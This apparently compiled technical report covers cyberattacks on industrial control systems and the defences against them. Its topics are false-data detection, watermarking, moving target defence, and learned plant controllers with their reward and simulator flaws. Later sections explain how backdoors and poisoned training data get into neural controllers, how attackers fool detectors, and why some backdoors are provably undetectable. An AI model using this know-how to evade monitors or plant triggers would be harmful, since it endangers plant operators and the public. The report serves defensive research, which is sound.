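On SWaT, the research water plant, a tank had its high-level alarm at 0.8 m and overflowed at 1.1 m, so an attacker had to hide 0.3 m of water to cause a spill. With the single-step test, hidden attacks averaging 40 minutes could cause an overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test could prevent a spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes, which is a lot for one tank. That rate is a rough estimate, based on about three false alarms in only eight hours of normal operation.

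A better model of the plant's acidity control delayed the attack but didn't stop it. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the filtration membranes. An attacker could reach that level undetected in under 3 minutes when detection relied on a linear model, and in just over 5 minutes when it relied on the best nonlinear one. The extra two minutes are useful only if someone can close a valve quickly enough.

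The controller can also limit the damage. Urbina and colleagues simulated grid frequency control with an attacker who altered commands on their way to the equipment while the frequency readings stayed true. When the controller responded only to the current error, the attacker could hold the frequency well away from 60 Hz. A controller that also responded to the accumulated error brought the frequency back, and the attacker could stay hidden only by reducing the false command to nothing. The frequency could still swing widely for a short time, which may be enough to damage a generator. Responding to accumulated error gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings, because the controller then corrected towards the wrong value.

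### Physical watermarking

In a plant that runs steadily, replayed readings also agree with the physics. Physical watermarking can expose them by adding a small secret random signal to the commands. The signal affects the true readings, so a recording shows the effects of an old signal instead of the current one.

Suppose the tank is in balance, with 30 litres per second flowing in and out. Each minute a random generator either adds 5 litres per second to the inflow or subtracts 5, so the level should rise or fall by 0.03 m. An attacker replays old readings from all the instruments. In about half of the minutes, the recorded change goes the wrong way, so the level differs from the prediction by 0.06 m, or 4.2 standard deviations of the noise. An alarm set at 4 standard deviations has roughly a 30% chance of detecting the replay in any one minute and a 97% chance within ten minutes. If the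 attacker has opened the inlet, staff would still have about seven minutes before the tank overflowed.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, give the general version for a stable plant with many sensors and actuators. The detector knows the secret signal φ and calculates its expected echo in the current readings:

pₖ = Σ CAᵗBφₖ₋ₜ

The matrices A, B and C describe how the plant changes, how commands affect it and what the sensors measure. The sum runs over all past steps t, but older signals count for less because their effects die away. The detector then calculates

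gₖ = (yₖ − pₖ)ᵀV⁻¹(yₖ − pₖ) − yₖᵀ(V + U)⁻¹yₖ

and raises an alarm when gₖ reaches a threshold. Here yₖ is the current set of readings, measured from their normal values, V is the covariance of their ordinary variation, and U is the covariance of the echo. The first term is large when the readings do not fit the current echo. The second measures how badly they fit the alternative explanation, that they contain an unrelated old echo. For a single sensor with V = U = 1 and an expected echo of 1, a true reading of 1 gives g = −0.5, and a replayed reading of −1 gives g = 3.5.

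The watermark makes the plant run less smoothly. In the tank, the random changes add up, and after an hour the level would wander by about 0.23 m (one standard deviation) unless the controller corrected it. A signal of 1 litre per second would disturb the tank much less, but the detector would need roughly 25 times as many readings for the same confidence and would be far too slow to prevent an overflow.

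Control engineers usually express this loss as a cost function that combines deviations from the target with the effort of moving the actuators. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) shows that the cost rises in proportion to the variance of the watermark, and gives an example in which it is 40% above the optimum. In that example, the detectable trace of a replay fades to zero without a watermark. Liu, Mo and colleagues choose the signal that gives the strongest echo for a given increase in cost. This usually means moving all the actuators together in a fixed proportion and randomly varying only the size of the movement. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) presents a different design, which combines random noise with randomly dropped commands.

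The method depends on keeping the watermark secret. Liu, Mo and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and replace every sensor value but does not know the watermark. An attacker who could also read the commands and had a good model of the plant could calculate the watermark's current effect on the readings and add it to the false ones. Stuxnet ran inside the PLC, where the commands are available, so a watermark would have had little chance of detecting an attacker there who also had such a model.

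A watermark also helps little against an error like Hc. The attacker adds a false amount to live readings instead of replacing them, so the readings still contain the echo of the current signal. Watermarking therefore complements the protection of meters but can't replace it.

Liu, Mo and colleagues tested their version, which learns the plant's parameters during operation, on a numerical example and a simulated industrial process. The tests support the mathematics but don't show whether operators would accept the extra movement of their valves and pumps, or how well the detector would work as equipment wears.

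### Changing the grid so that old knowledge fails

An attacker needs an accurate H to construct an error of the form Hc. Moving target defence changes the system from time to time so that the attacker's H becomes out of date. In a transmission grid, operators can do this with D-FACTS devices, which adjust a line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). An error calculated from the old H is then no longer consistent with the new H.

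This helps where power can take more than one path. It would not help in the three-meter example, because the total there is the sum of the two flows whatever the reactances are. Even with more than one path, a modest change in reactance exposes large false changes but can miss small ones. Suppose two identical lines share 100 MW equally, and the operator raises the reactance of one by 20%. The flows become about 45 and 55 MW. An attacker who still assumes an equal split and wants to show 10 MW too much adds 5 MW to each line's reading, but the correct additions are now about 4.5 and 5.5 MW. The mismatch of half a megawatt on each line is smaller than the noise of a 1 MW meter. Adding 100 MW the same way would leave a mismatch of about 4.5 MW on each line, which is much easier to detect.

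Xiao and Weng measure this by calculating how far the attacked readings are from the nearest set that the changed grid could produce:

D = average of min ‖h′(s) + a − h′(s̃)‖²

Here h′ is the model after the change, a is the error calculated from the old model, and the minimum is over all possible grid conditions s̃. The average covers a range of operating conditions and attacks, and gives more weight to accurate meters. The defence also raises the cost of generation, because reactances are normally set to keep that cost low. Xiao and Weng multiply the increase by a weight that the operator chooses and subtract the result from D. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) also uses this increase as the cost of the defence, and minimises it while achieving a required level of protection.

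Most earlier methods calculate a single best plan for each operating condition. Grids often return to similar conditions, so the same few plans recur and an attacker could learn them. Xiao and Weng trained a generative model to propose many different plans, from which the operator can choose. In simulations on grids with 118 and 300 buses, the model produced plans with a better balance of security and cost than the older methods did, in about a tenth of the computing time. Xiao and Weng cite earlier analysis suggesting that changing the reactances once an hour may be enough, given how long an attacker would need to learn the new settings.

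### Moving the network addresses of controllers

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a moving target defence for waterworks and similar plants that changes network addresses instead of physical settings. An intruder has to find a PLC before tampering with it, and in most plants its address stays the same for years. BALLAST gives each device a temporary address from a pool of 32 and changes it every 2 to 10 minutes. The network translates between real and temporary addresses, so nobody has to reconfigure the devices. BALLAST also slows down and then blocks any computer that repeatedly tries unused addresses.

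Changing addresses can disturb the plant, because a lost or late message may leave a valve in the wrong position. BALLAST therefore keeps the old address valid for about 16 milliseconds after a change, so that messages already on their way can arrive. Before each change, a neural network trained on plant records also predicts the effect on tank levels and acidity. The addresses stay as they are if a predicted value is too close to an alarm limit or the change would take more than 50 milliseconds to install. These checks rejected about 10% of the proposed changes.

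The researchers tested BALLAST on an emulated network connected to a simulation of SWaT, in 50 runs of 30 minutes each. They compared it with a network that had fixed addresses and with RL-MTD, an earlier method that also learns when to change addresses but doesn't predict the effect on the plant.

| | Fixed addresses | RL-MTD | BALLAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's probes that reached a device | 99.5% | 12.4% | 14.8% |
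| Time to find all the devices | 12.4 s | 310.8 s | 295.5 s |
| Excursions beyond alarm limits, all runs | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Lost messages | 0% | 5.90% | 0.08% |
| Control error (mean squared) | 0.042 | 0.920 | 0.048 |

BALLAST gave up a little protection and in return barely disturbed the process. Changing addresses at random times, with no checks, caused 18 excursions and a control error of 1.850, both worse than with no defence. BALLAST caused eight excursions when Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues removed its prediction check.

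The absence of excursions in 50 runs is only limited evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% per run (at 95% confidence), or almost three a day. The difference between zero and five affected runs is also not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.056). Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule, such as changing addresses only when the process is close to its set point, might work as well as the neural network, but they did not test one.

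The predictions also become less reliable as equipment wears. When the model's value for a pump's efficiency was off by 10%, there was one excursion in 50 runs, and a combination of faults caused five. An attacker could also corrupt the neural network through its training data. When 10% of the records were false, the network approved a harmful change in 78.5% of trials. A separate check of the water balance, which uses no learned model, reduced this to 12.1%.

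BALLAST improves security only by hindering the search for a target. An intruder can still find every device in less than five minutes, although the addresses soon change again. BALLAST doesn't stop someone who already knows a PLC's real address, for example from a compromised engineering workstation, and it doesn't inspect the commands they send. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also exclude an attacker who alters sensor readings and command records together so that the water balance still adds up. They suggest comparing a tank's level with an estimate from the flows in several stages, which would force that attacker to falsify readings from more instruments.

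BALLAST has not been tested in the field or even on industrial network hardware. Published measurements of six commercial network switches suggest that some would handle its address changes badly. Two slowed to 12 to 30 rule updates a second under the conditions BALLAST creates, compared with about 42,000 in the emulation. The researchers are preparing tests with Siemens PLCs and real switches, and expect the first results in early 2027.

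## Where do learned controllers run plants, and what faults can they conceal?

Learned controllers run a distillation tower in Japan, part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia and the cooling of some large data centres. Companies describe advisory software and short trials in much the same language as controllers in regular service, so it is easy to overestimate how many are in use. In closed-loop control, the software sends commands to the equipment without anyone approving them. Advisory software only recommends settings, so the operator who decides whether to use them has a chance to notice a strange one.

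### Chemical and gas plants

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a learned controller at its Yokkaichi plant for more than four years. The controller runs a tower that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes, because conventional automatic control had failed to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

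The automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning to control an ENEOS chemical plant. In this method, software learns by trial and error which actions increase a numerical reward. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, the software was first trained on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in those they accepted. The software then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous operation) still active.

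In early 2022 the controller ran for 35 days with no manual takeover and no substandard product. ENEOS says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control did. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's official adoption after a field test of almost a year.

During the 35 days, several operators phoned their manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say they now trust it and learn from it. But an operator can't tell at first whether an unfamiliar command is an improvement or a fault.

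It is also unclear how much of the four-year record comes from a single model. According to the same account, a more stable version replaced the original in April 2022. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a Yokogawa presentation, lists zero model changes over three years of operation, but also reports that the model learned new process dynamics after a plant modification in the second year. It does not explain how the model could learn them without changing.

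Yokogawa used the same algorithm at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated AI agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal. This process washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then uses steam to drive them out so that the plant can reuse the solution.

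Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant. It introduced them in three phases, optimising one section after another until they controlled the core process. The agents work through the plant's existing control system, so its safety functions still apply. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the interlocks remained intact and that the simulated tests covered a wide range of disturbances.

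The initial results were 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, and far fewer manual interventions. These are the companies' own figures, from an evaluation that was still under way, and the announcement gives neither the measurement period nor the baseline. Engineer Live also writes that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but Yokogawa says only that they can do so "to a certain extent".

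Honeywell's project with the petrochemical company Borouge, at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, is at an earlier stage. The companies completed a proof of concept in live production in January 2026, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The results only "indicate the potential" to achieve the widely quoted gains, such as 20% less downtime. Honeywell has since launched the product, which makes recommendations and automated decisions. But Borouge was still assessing whether to extend it, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026).

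Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses AI models in live production at Marl and Antwerp, but only to recommend changes, and operators review each recommendation before acting. The models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations. Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models. Evonik is now developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically.

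### Cooling systems and power grids

In 2016 Google introduced software that recommended settings for cooling its data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the software could apply the settings itself. By 2018 it could (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and sent the best ones to the local control system, which checked them against its own limits.

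DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the equipment maker Trane then tested a similar algorithm in a university's cooling plant and a large commercial building. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm alternated daily with the conventional controller for three months at each site. They compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Meta trained its cooling software on a physics-based simulator, as it described in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Meta has since extended this approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026).

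The savings reported for these systems have different baselines:

| System | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | about 30% of cooling energy | performance before AI control |
| University and commercial building | about 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy | a tuned conventional controller, on alternate days |
| Meta pilot | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water | not stated |

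The alternating trials are the best evidence in the table, and they found the smallest energy savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings figures are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

There is less evidence of learned controllers in power grids. The real-world cases in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mostly concern cooling data centres and other buildings, which use power from the grid but don't control it. This suggests that learned control of the grid itself was still mainly a research subject in 2024, though it is weak evidence about current use.

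### Errors in the simulator or the reward

Luo and colleagues describe their task as a search for a policy, a rule that turns readings into commands. The policy should

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to a_min ≤ aₜ ≤ a_max and c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …) ≤ u

Here sₜ is the set of readings at step t, aₜ is the set of commands, and rₜ is the reward, in this case the negative of the energy used. E is the expected value, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The first constraint limits the commands, and the second limits the readings, for example by capping a temperature. A controller can solve this problem perfectly and still be dangerous if the formula describes the plant incorrectly.

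A simulator error affects the expected value. Suppose the tank from the earlier sections keeps filling for five minutes after the controller commands the inlet valve to close, and the simulator uses a cross-section of 12 m² instead of the actual 10 m². The simulated level rises 0.5 m in that time. A controller rewarded for storing as much water as possible learns to command the valve closed at 3.45 m, so the simulated level peaks at 3.95 m, just below the rim. In the real tank the level rises 0.6 m, to 4.05 m, and the water overflows, even though the controller would have passed every test on the simulator.

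Someone could also plant such an error, much as fast16 corrupted physics simulations. The published accounts of ENEOS and Fadhili don't mention any simulator error that reached the plant. Six months of operator review would probably have exposed a large error that appeared in ordinary conditions, but not one that appeared only when a tank was nearly full.

A reward that omits a hazard is harder to notice, because the controller does exactly what its designers asked. Luo and colleagues' reward counted only energy, so every other requirement had to be written as limits, 59 on commands and 24 on readings. Facility managers had never needed to state these so precisely. One rule stopped chillers, the machines that cool the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Without it, a controller might have saved energy by switching them constantly, and the energy record would have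 shown the savings but not the wear on the machines.

The researchers found badly written limits during the live trials, but the examples they give were too strict. Sometimes the software found no permitted command, or the conventional controller did something sensible that the software was not allowed to do, but a missing limit produces neither sign.

### Conditions missing from training

The tank network in the first section had no training data from above 3.5 m. Long operation fills such gaps only slowly. A situation that arises about once in ten years had a 1% chance of arising during ENEOS's 35-day trial, and about a one-in-three chance in four years.

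Gaps in the data can be less obvious than a missing water level. Suppose the tank's old controller always ran the outlet pump at the same speed. A model trained on those records can predict the level accurately without using the pump speed. When the model is used to choose a speed, it predicts the same effect for every speed.

Luo and colleagues found this fault in their own early models, though ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal it. The conventional controller had followed fixed rules, so many settings in its records never changed, and the models learned to ignore the commands.

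The researchers exposed it by taking a recorded situation, changing one command and comparing the predicted effect with the one that engineers and plant data led them to expect. At a cooling load of about 700 kW, for example, two chillers use more energy than one, while at 2,800 kW they use less. The team combined a few dozen such relationships into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale

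The scale makes different quantities comparable. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model. To improve it, the team kept only 50 of the 176 available readings as inputs. They also trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional one. Some models then had larger prediction errors, which the team accepted because the models captured the effects of commands better.

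This is a good test for accidental faults and would be worth copying in other plants. But it covers only relationships that an engineer thinks to check, so it would probably miss a backdoor.

Another defence is to estimate how uncertain the controller is. Luo and colleagues trained several networks on the same data, with different random starting weights. In familiar conditions the networks tend to agree, and in unfamiliar ones they tend to differ. The controller rejects a command if

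μ + ασ > u

where μ is the average prediction, σ the spread between the networks, α a chosen safety factor and u the limit. Suppose the tank's limit is 3.9 m and α is 2. If the networks predict a peak of 3.6 m with a spread of 0.1 m, the result is 3.8 m and the command passes. With the same average and a spread of 0.2 m, the result is 4.0 m and the controller rejects it. But networks trained on the same flawed records can all agree on the same wrong answer.

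### Plants that change

In Luo and colleagues' trials, scale and dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient, and cleaning suddenly restored their efficiency. The temperature sensors also drifted. When only one chiller runs, its outlet should be at about the same temperature as the pipe it feeds, so the difference between the two readings showed the drift, as well as a jump when someone recalibrated the sensors.

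The learned controller had adapted to some of these sensor errors, which is useful until a technician corrects them. If a sensor reads 1 °C too high and the controller has learned to subtract 1 °C, then after the repair it will act on a temperature that is 1 °C too low until it relearns.

Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far. This limits drift, but the model that staff tested last month is no longer the one controlling the plant. Through retraining, false readings from one day can also affect the controller's behaviour the next day.

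### Tampered data and backdoors

Training data from real buildings often contains accidental errors. Luo and colleagues found missing values, stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and sensors that used different units from the controller's limits. With mismatched units, a controller could compare a limit of 10 °C with a reading in degrees Fahrenheit. Staff caught some of these errors only because they were watching the controller closely.

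So far, deliberate tampering has been publicly reported only in experiments. In simulations of BALLAST, the address-changing defence described earlier, false training records led a neural network to approve harmful changes in most trials. An attacker could similarly teach a tank controller to leave the inlet open by adding training records in which a high level always fell by itself.

A backdoor acts only when a particular input, the trigger, appears, such as the rare pattern of readings in the first section's tank example. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, showed in simulation that a robot's neural controller can carry a backdoor that does not affect its normal performance. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, found that reinforcement learning with explicit safety constraints is also vulnerable to backdoors.

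Neither experiment involved an industrial plant, and none of the accounts of the plants above reports a backdoor. The lack of reports is weak evidence that these plants have none, because a backdoor does not show in normal operation.

### Watching the controller's behaviour

Many defences against backdoors in reinforcement learning try to reconstruct the trigger or look for a drop in reward, and then retrain the controller. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead monitor the controller's actions, so their method needs no knowledge of the trigger and no retraining. They argue that a backdoor changes how often a controller takes each action, even when no trigger is present.

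At each step the controller gives every possible action a probability. BehaviorGuard compares these with the values from clean runs:

BDSₜ = ½ × Σ [(pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) ÷ σₖ]²

In the behavioural drift score (BDS), pₜ,ₖ is the probability of action k at step t, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a valve controller can open, hold or close, with normal probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% and standard deviations of 5, 8 and 5 percentage points. Probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% give a score of 1. Probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% give 7.1, although "hold" is still the most likely action and the valve would not move in either case.

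To judge a whole run, BehaviorGuard calculates the average score and the share of steps with rare scores. It expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its value in clean runs, then adds the two numbers and divides the sum by √2. It flags the run if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs, so it flags about one clean run in twenty.

BehaviorGuard can also intervene during a run. If five steps in a row have unusually high scores, it begins replacing some of the controller's actions. At each step where the alarm persists, it has a 50% chance of substituting the action that was most common at the same point in clean runs.

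Yu and colleagues tested BehaviorGuard on Atari video games and simulated contests between agents. In the four Atari games, the area under the detection curve was above 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one game, Seaquest, an active backdoor reduced the average score from 1,663 to 141, and BehaviorGuard restored it to 1,656. Against attacks designed to keep rewards looking normal, BehaviorGuard recovered all of the lost performance, while the best competing method, SHINE, recovered 72%. The two methods performed about equally well against ordinary attacks.

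Setup and 1,000 test games took 35 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE. Monitoring added about 18% to the running time, a small delay for a controller that acts only every few minutes.

A plant would be a much harder test. The method needs clean runs for comparison, and an operator who has bought a controller may have no copy known to be clean. Yu and colleagues suggest using historical records, but records from the same controller may already contain the bias the method is meant to detect. Records from the previous controller would not help much either, because the new one is supposed to behave differently. The operator would also have to recalibrate the method after the plant or the controller changed.

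A bigger problem is that BehaviorGuard chooses its substitute actions by the number of steps since the start, not by the current situation. A video game begins much the same way each time, but a tank may be nearly empty at eight one morning and nearly full at eight the next. Opening the inlet because that was the usual command at eight could itself cause an overflow.

The response may also come too late. If a controller acts every five minutes, as Google's does, waiting for five suspicious steps in a row takes at least 20 minutes, but the tank overflows in under 17. Acting on a single suspicious step would be faster, but the threshold flags 5% of normal steps, or about 14 a day. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the method against attackers who try to keep the drift small, and they leave continuous actions, such as valve positions, to future work.

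### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Yu and colleagues call the change in behaviour inevitable, but that cannot be true of every learned system if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can give it a backdoor that no efficient method will find. They define such a backdoor by two properties:

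- Anyone with a secret key can take an input x and produce a slightly different input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove different versions of the result, depending on what the examiner can see:

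| What the examiner can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| answers to chosen inputs | any classifier | nobody can forge a certain kind of digital signature |
| all weights and training data | random Fourier features, a simple method that fits a model to random waves | certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, or lattices, are hard |
| all weights and training data | networks with one hidden layer of random units | finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network is hard |

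In the first version, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature, so more testing doesn't help. An investigator who recorded a successful attack could replay that input but could not use it to construct another. In the other two versions, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even someone who inspects all the weights finds nothing suspicious.

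The result also limits robustness certificates, which are meant to show that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. A backdoored model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though a small change to any input can reverse its answer.

How far this applies to plants depends on the controller. One that only decides whether to open or close a valve is a classifier, so the first version covers it. The versions that defeat inspection cover only simple models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other common training methods allow the same thing. So inspection might find backdoors in a typical deep network, but there is no proof that it will. To activate such a backdoor, the attacker must also feed the controller slightly altered readings, which is harder if the operator protects the sensors and their connections.

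All three versions depend on problems that researchers believe are hard but have not proved to be. The first would still hold if one signature scheme were broken, as long as another remained secure. But each of the other two depends on a single family of problems, and an efficient algorithm for that family would invalidate the proof. A modestly faster algorithm would leave the proof intact but might make backdoors in small models detectable. Even if one of the proofs failed, operators would still need a practical detector.

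Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor. They therefore consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The simplest is further training, but they show the signature-based backdoors can survive it. A customer could also demand proof that the trainer ran an agreed program correctly, using random numbers the trainer did not choose. This works if the trainer supplies only computing power, but it is much harder if the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise, as a plant usually does when it buys a controller from an automation company.

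The remaining method adds random noise to the input. Suppose an attacker has to shift the tank's level reading by 0.005 m to activate the backdoor. The operator could give the controller many copies of the reading, each with a random error of about 0.02 m, and use the most common output. The attacker's shift would then usually have little effect. But the operator has to know roughly how large the shift is. If the backdoor responded only to a shift of 0.5 m, noise large enough to mask that shift would also prevent the controller from distinguishing a level of 3.0 m from one of 3.5 m.

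## How does a non-learned safety layer limit a learned controller?

An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor in a learned controller can still limit what the controller does to the plant. A non-learned safety layer checks the controller's commands or the state of the process against fixed rules that engineers can read and analyse. The rules treat a command that would overflow a tank the same way whether it comes from a backdoor, a gap in the training data or a badly written reward.

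Building the limits into the training is not enough to keep a plant within them. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that process plants typically need their limits met at every time step, during training as well as in service. Standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly ensures that a fully trained controller meets them on average, so a tank could still overflow even if its average level is acceptable.

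### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted a safe way to try new control software on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a learned controller that normally runs the plant, a simpler fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two controls the equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to match everything the learned controller can do. For the tank, the fallback might only close the inlet.

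The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent an overflow. Suppose the inlet valve takes a minute to close. The water rises by up to 0.12 m in that time, so the fallback is certain to succeed from any level up to 3.88 m. These levels form the recovery region, which control engineers often call the region of attraction. If the monitor checks the level once a minute, the water can rise another 0.12 m before the next check, so the monitor must switch at

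4.0 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 3.76 m.

This assumes that the outlet pump keeps running. If the pump can stop at the same moment, all 50 litres per second stay in the tank and the level rises 0.30 m a minute. The monitor must then switch at 3.40 m, and an engineer who overlooks the pump builds a hidden fault into the safety layer.

For a plant with many interacting variables, engineers can look for a quantity that always falls while the fallback is in control, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. This Lyapunov method underestimates the region from which the fallback can keep the plant safe, so its errors are on the safe side. Engineers can also calculate every state the plant could reach, which is more exact but may take too long during operation.

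Either method is only as good as its model of the plant. The clearest measurements of this problem come from *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), which studied a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. A monitor predicted where each command would take the robot and switched to a fallback controller if no fallback could recover from there. In 4,000 simulated runs with reversed steering commands, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of its path.

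On the real robot, with wheel slip and delays that the model left out, the same monitor let it stray 5 to 11 m. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead still failed in two of nine test conditions. The robot stayed within the limit in all nine only when the monitor predicted 0.75 seconds ahead, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m. In a later test on an outdoor track with a neural network in charge, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, which is encouraging but based on only three runs.

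The monitor and fallback also need protection from the learned controller's software. Nesti and colleagues ran all three on one chip under a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The neural network ran under Linux in one part, and the monitor, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors were in the other. A late output from the network, or an intruder in its software, could then trigger the fallback but not disable it. They tested the design on a pendulum and a small rover.

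### Correcting a command

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely, but a control barrier function changes a command only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may shrink quickly when it is large but must stop shrinking as it reaches zero. For the tank, h is the distance from the water to the rim, 4.0 − L, where L is the level. With α set to 0.005 per second, the rule becomes

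dL/dt ≤ 0.005 × (4.0 − L)

At 3.8 m, the level may rise no faster than 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001 m/s. With a cross-section of 10 m², the inflow may therefore exceed the outflow by at most 10 litres per second. The outflow is 30 litres per second, so the inflow may be at most 40. If the learned controller requests 50, the filter cuts the flow to 40, but it leaves a request for 35 unchanged.

| Level | Fastest permitted rise | Largest permitted inflow |
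|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 0.0025 m/s | 55 litres per second |
| 3.6 m | 0.0020 m/s | 50 litres per second |
| 3.8 m | 0.0010 m/s | 40 litres per second |
| 3.9 m | 0.0005 m/s | 35 litres per second |
| 4.0 m | 0 | 30 litres per second |

The filter therefore does not restrict a controller that always requests 50 litres per second while the level is below 3.6 m. Above that, if the filter adjusts the flow continuously, the distance to the rim halves about every 2 minutes 20 seconds and never reaches zero. But the filter has to act often enough. With one reading every five minutes, the 40 litres per second permitted at 3.8 m would raise the level by 0.3 m before the next correction, and the tank would overflow.

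With several valves or generators, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the requested one. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, give the solution for a single limit of the form a + b·u ≥ c:

u = u₀ + b × max(0, d) ÷ ‖b‖², where d = c − a − b·u₀

Here u₀ is the requested command, u the corrected one, and d the amount by which the request breaks the limit. For the tank, a is 0.003, b is −0.1 and c is −0.001, with flows in cubic metres per second. A request of 0.05 gives d = 0.001 and a corrected inflow of 0.04, or 40 litres per second, as before.

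Albustami and colleagues tested such a filter in simulations of two standard power grids with conventional controllers. In the larger grid, which has 39 buses and ten generators, the filter had to keep voltages between 95% and 105% of their nominal value. When demand rose 15% in one second, the filter reduced the worst violation, measured by h, by a factor of 5.6. This corresponds to a lowest voltage of about 92% instead of 84%, still below the 95% limit. When demand rose 20% in two seconds, the grid collapsed without the filter but survived the simulation with it, although voltages again went outside the limits.

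The filter could not do more because the generators' controls had reached the end of their permitted range. No command then satisfies the rule, so the filter applies the one that breaks it least. Albustami and colleagues' proof that limits would hold covers only much milder disturbances, such as a 2% rise in demand.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, found the same weakness in a different design. They put a small filter in each of the inverters that connect sources such as batteries and solar plants to a simulated 39-bus grid. Each filter used only the frequency measured at its own location. When demand suddenly rose by a total of 525 MW, the filters kept the frequency at every inverter within 0.07 Hz of its target, which the inverters' ordinary controls had failed to do. But when the researchers limited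 the inverters' power, two reached their maximum, and the frequency at one fell below the limit. The filters also failed when their time constant was above about 0.012 seconds, because they reacted too slowly.

### Hard-wired trips and integrity levels

The tank's float switch uses a much simpler rule. When the water reaches 3.9 m, the switch cuts power to a spring-loaded shut-off valve, which closes. The learned controller has no connection to this circuit, and the switch works the same way whichever command caused the high level. The valve must close within 50 seconds if the outlet pump is running, or 20 seconds if the pump has stopped.

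The international standards for safety instrumented systems, IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart IEC 61511, grade such a function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a trip that the plant needs no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Probability that the trip fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
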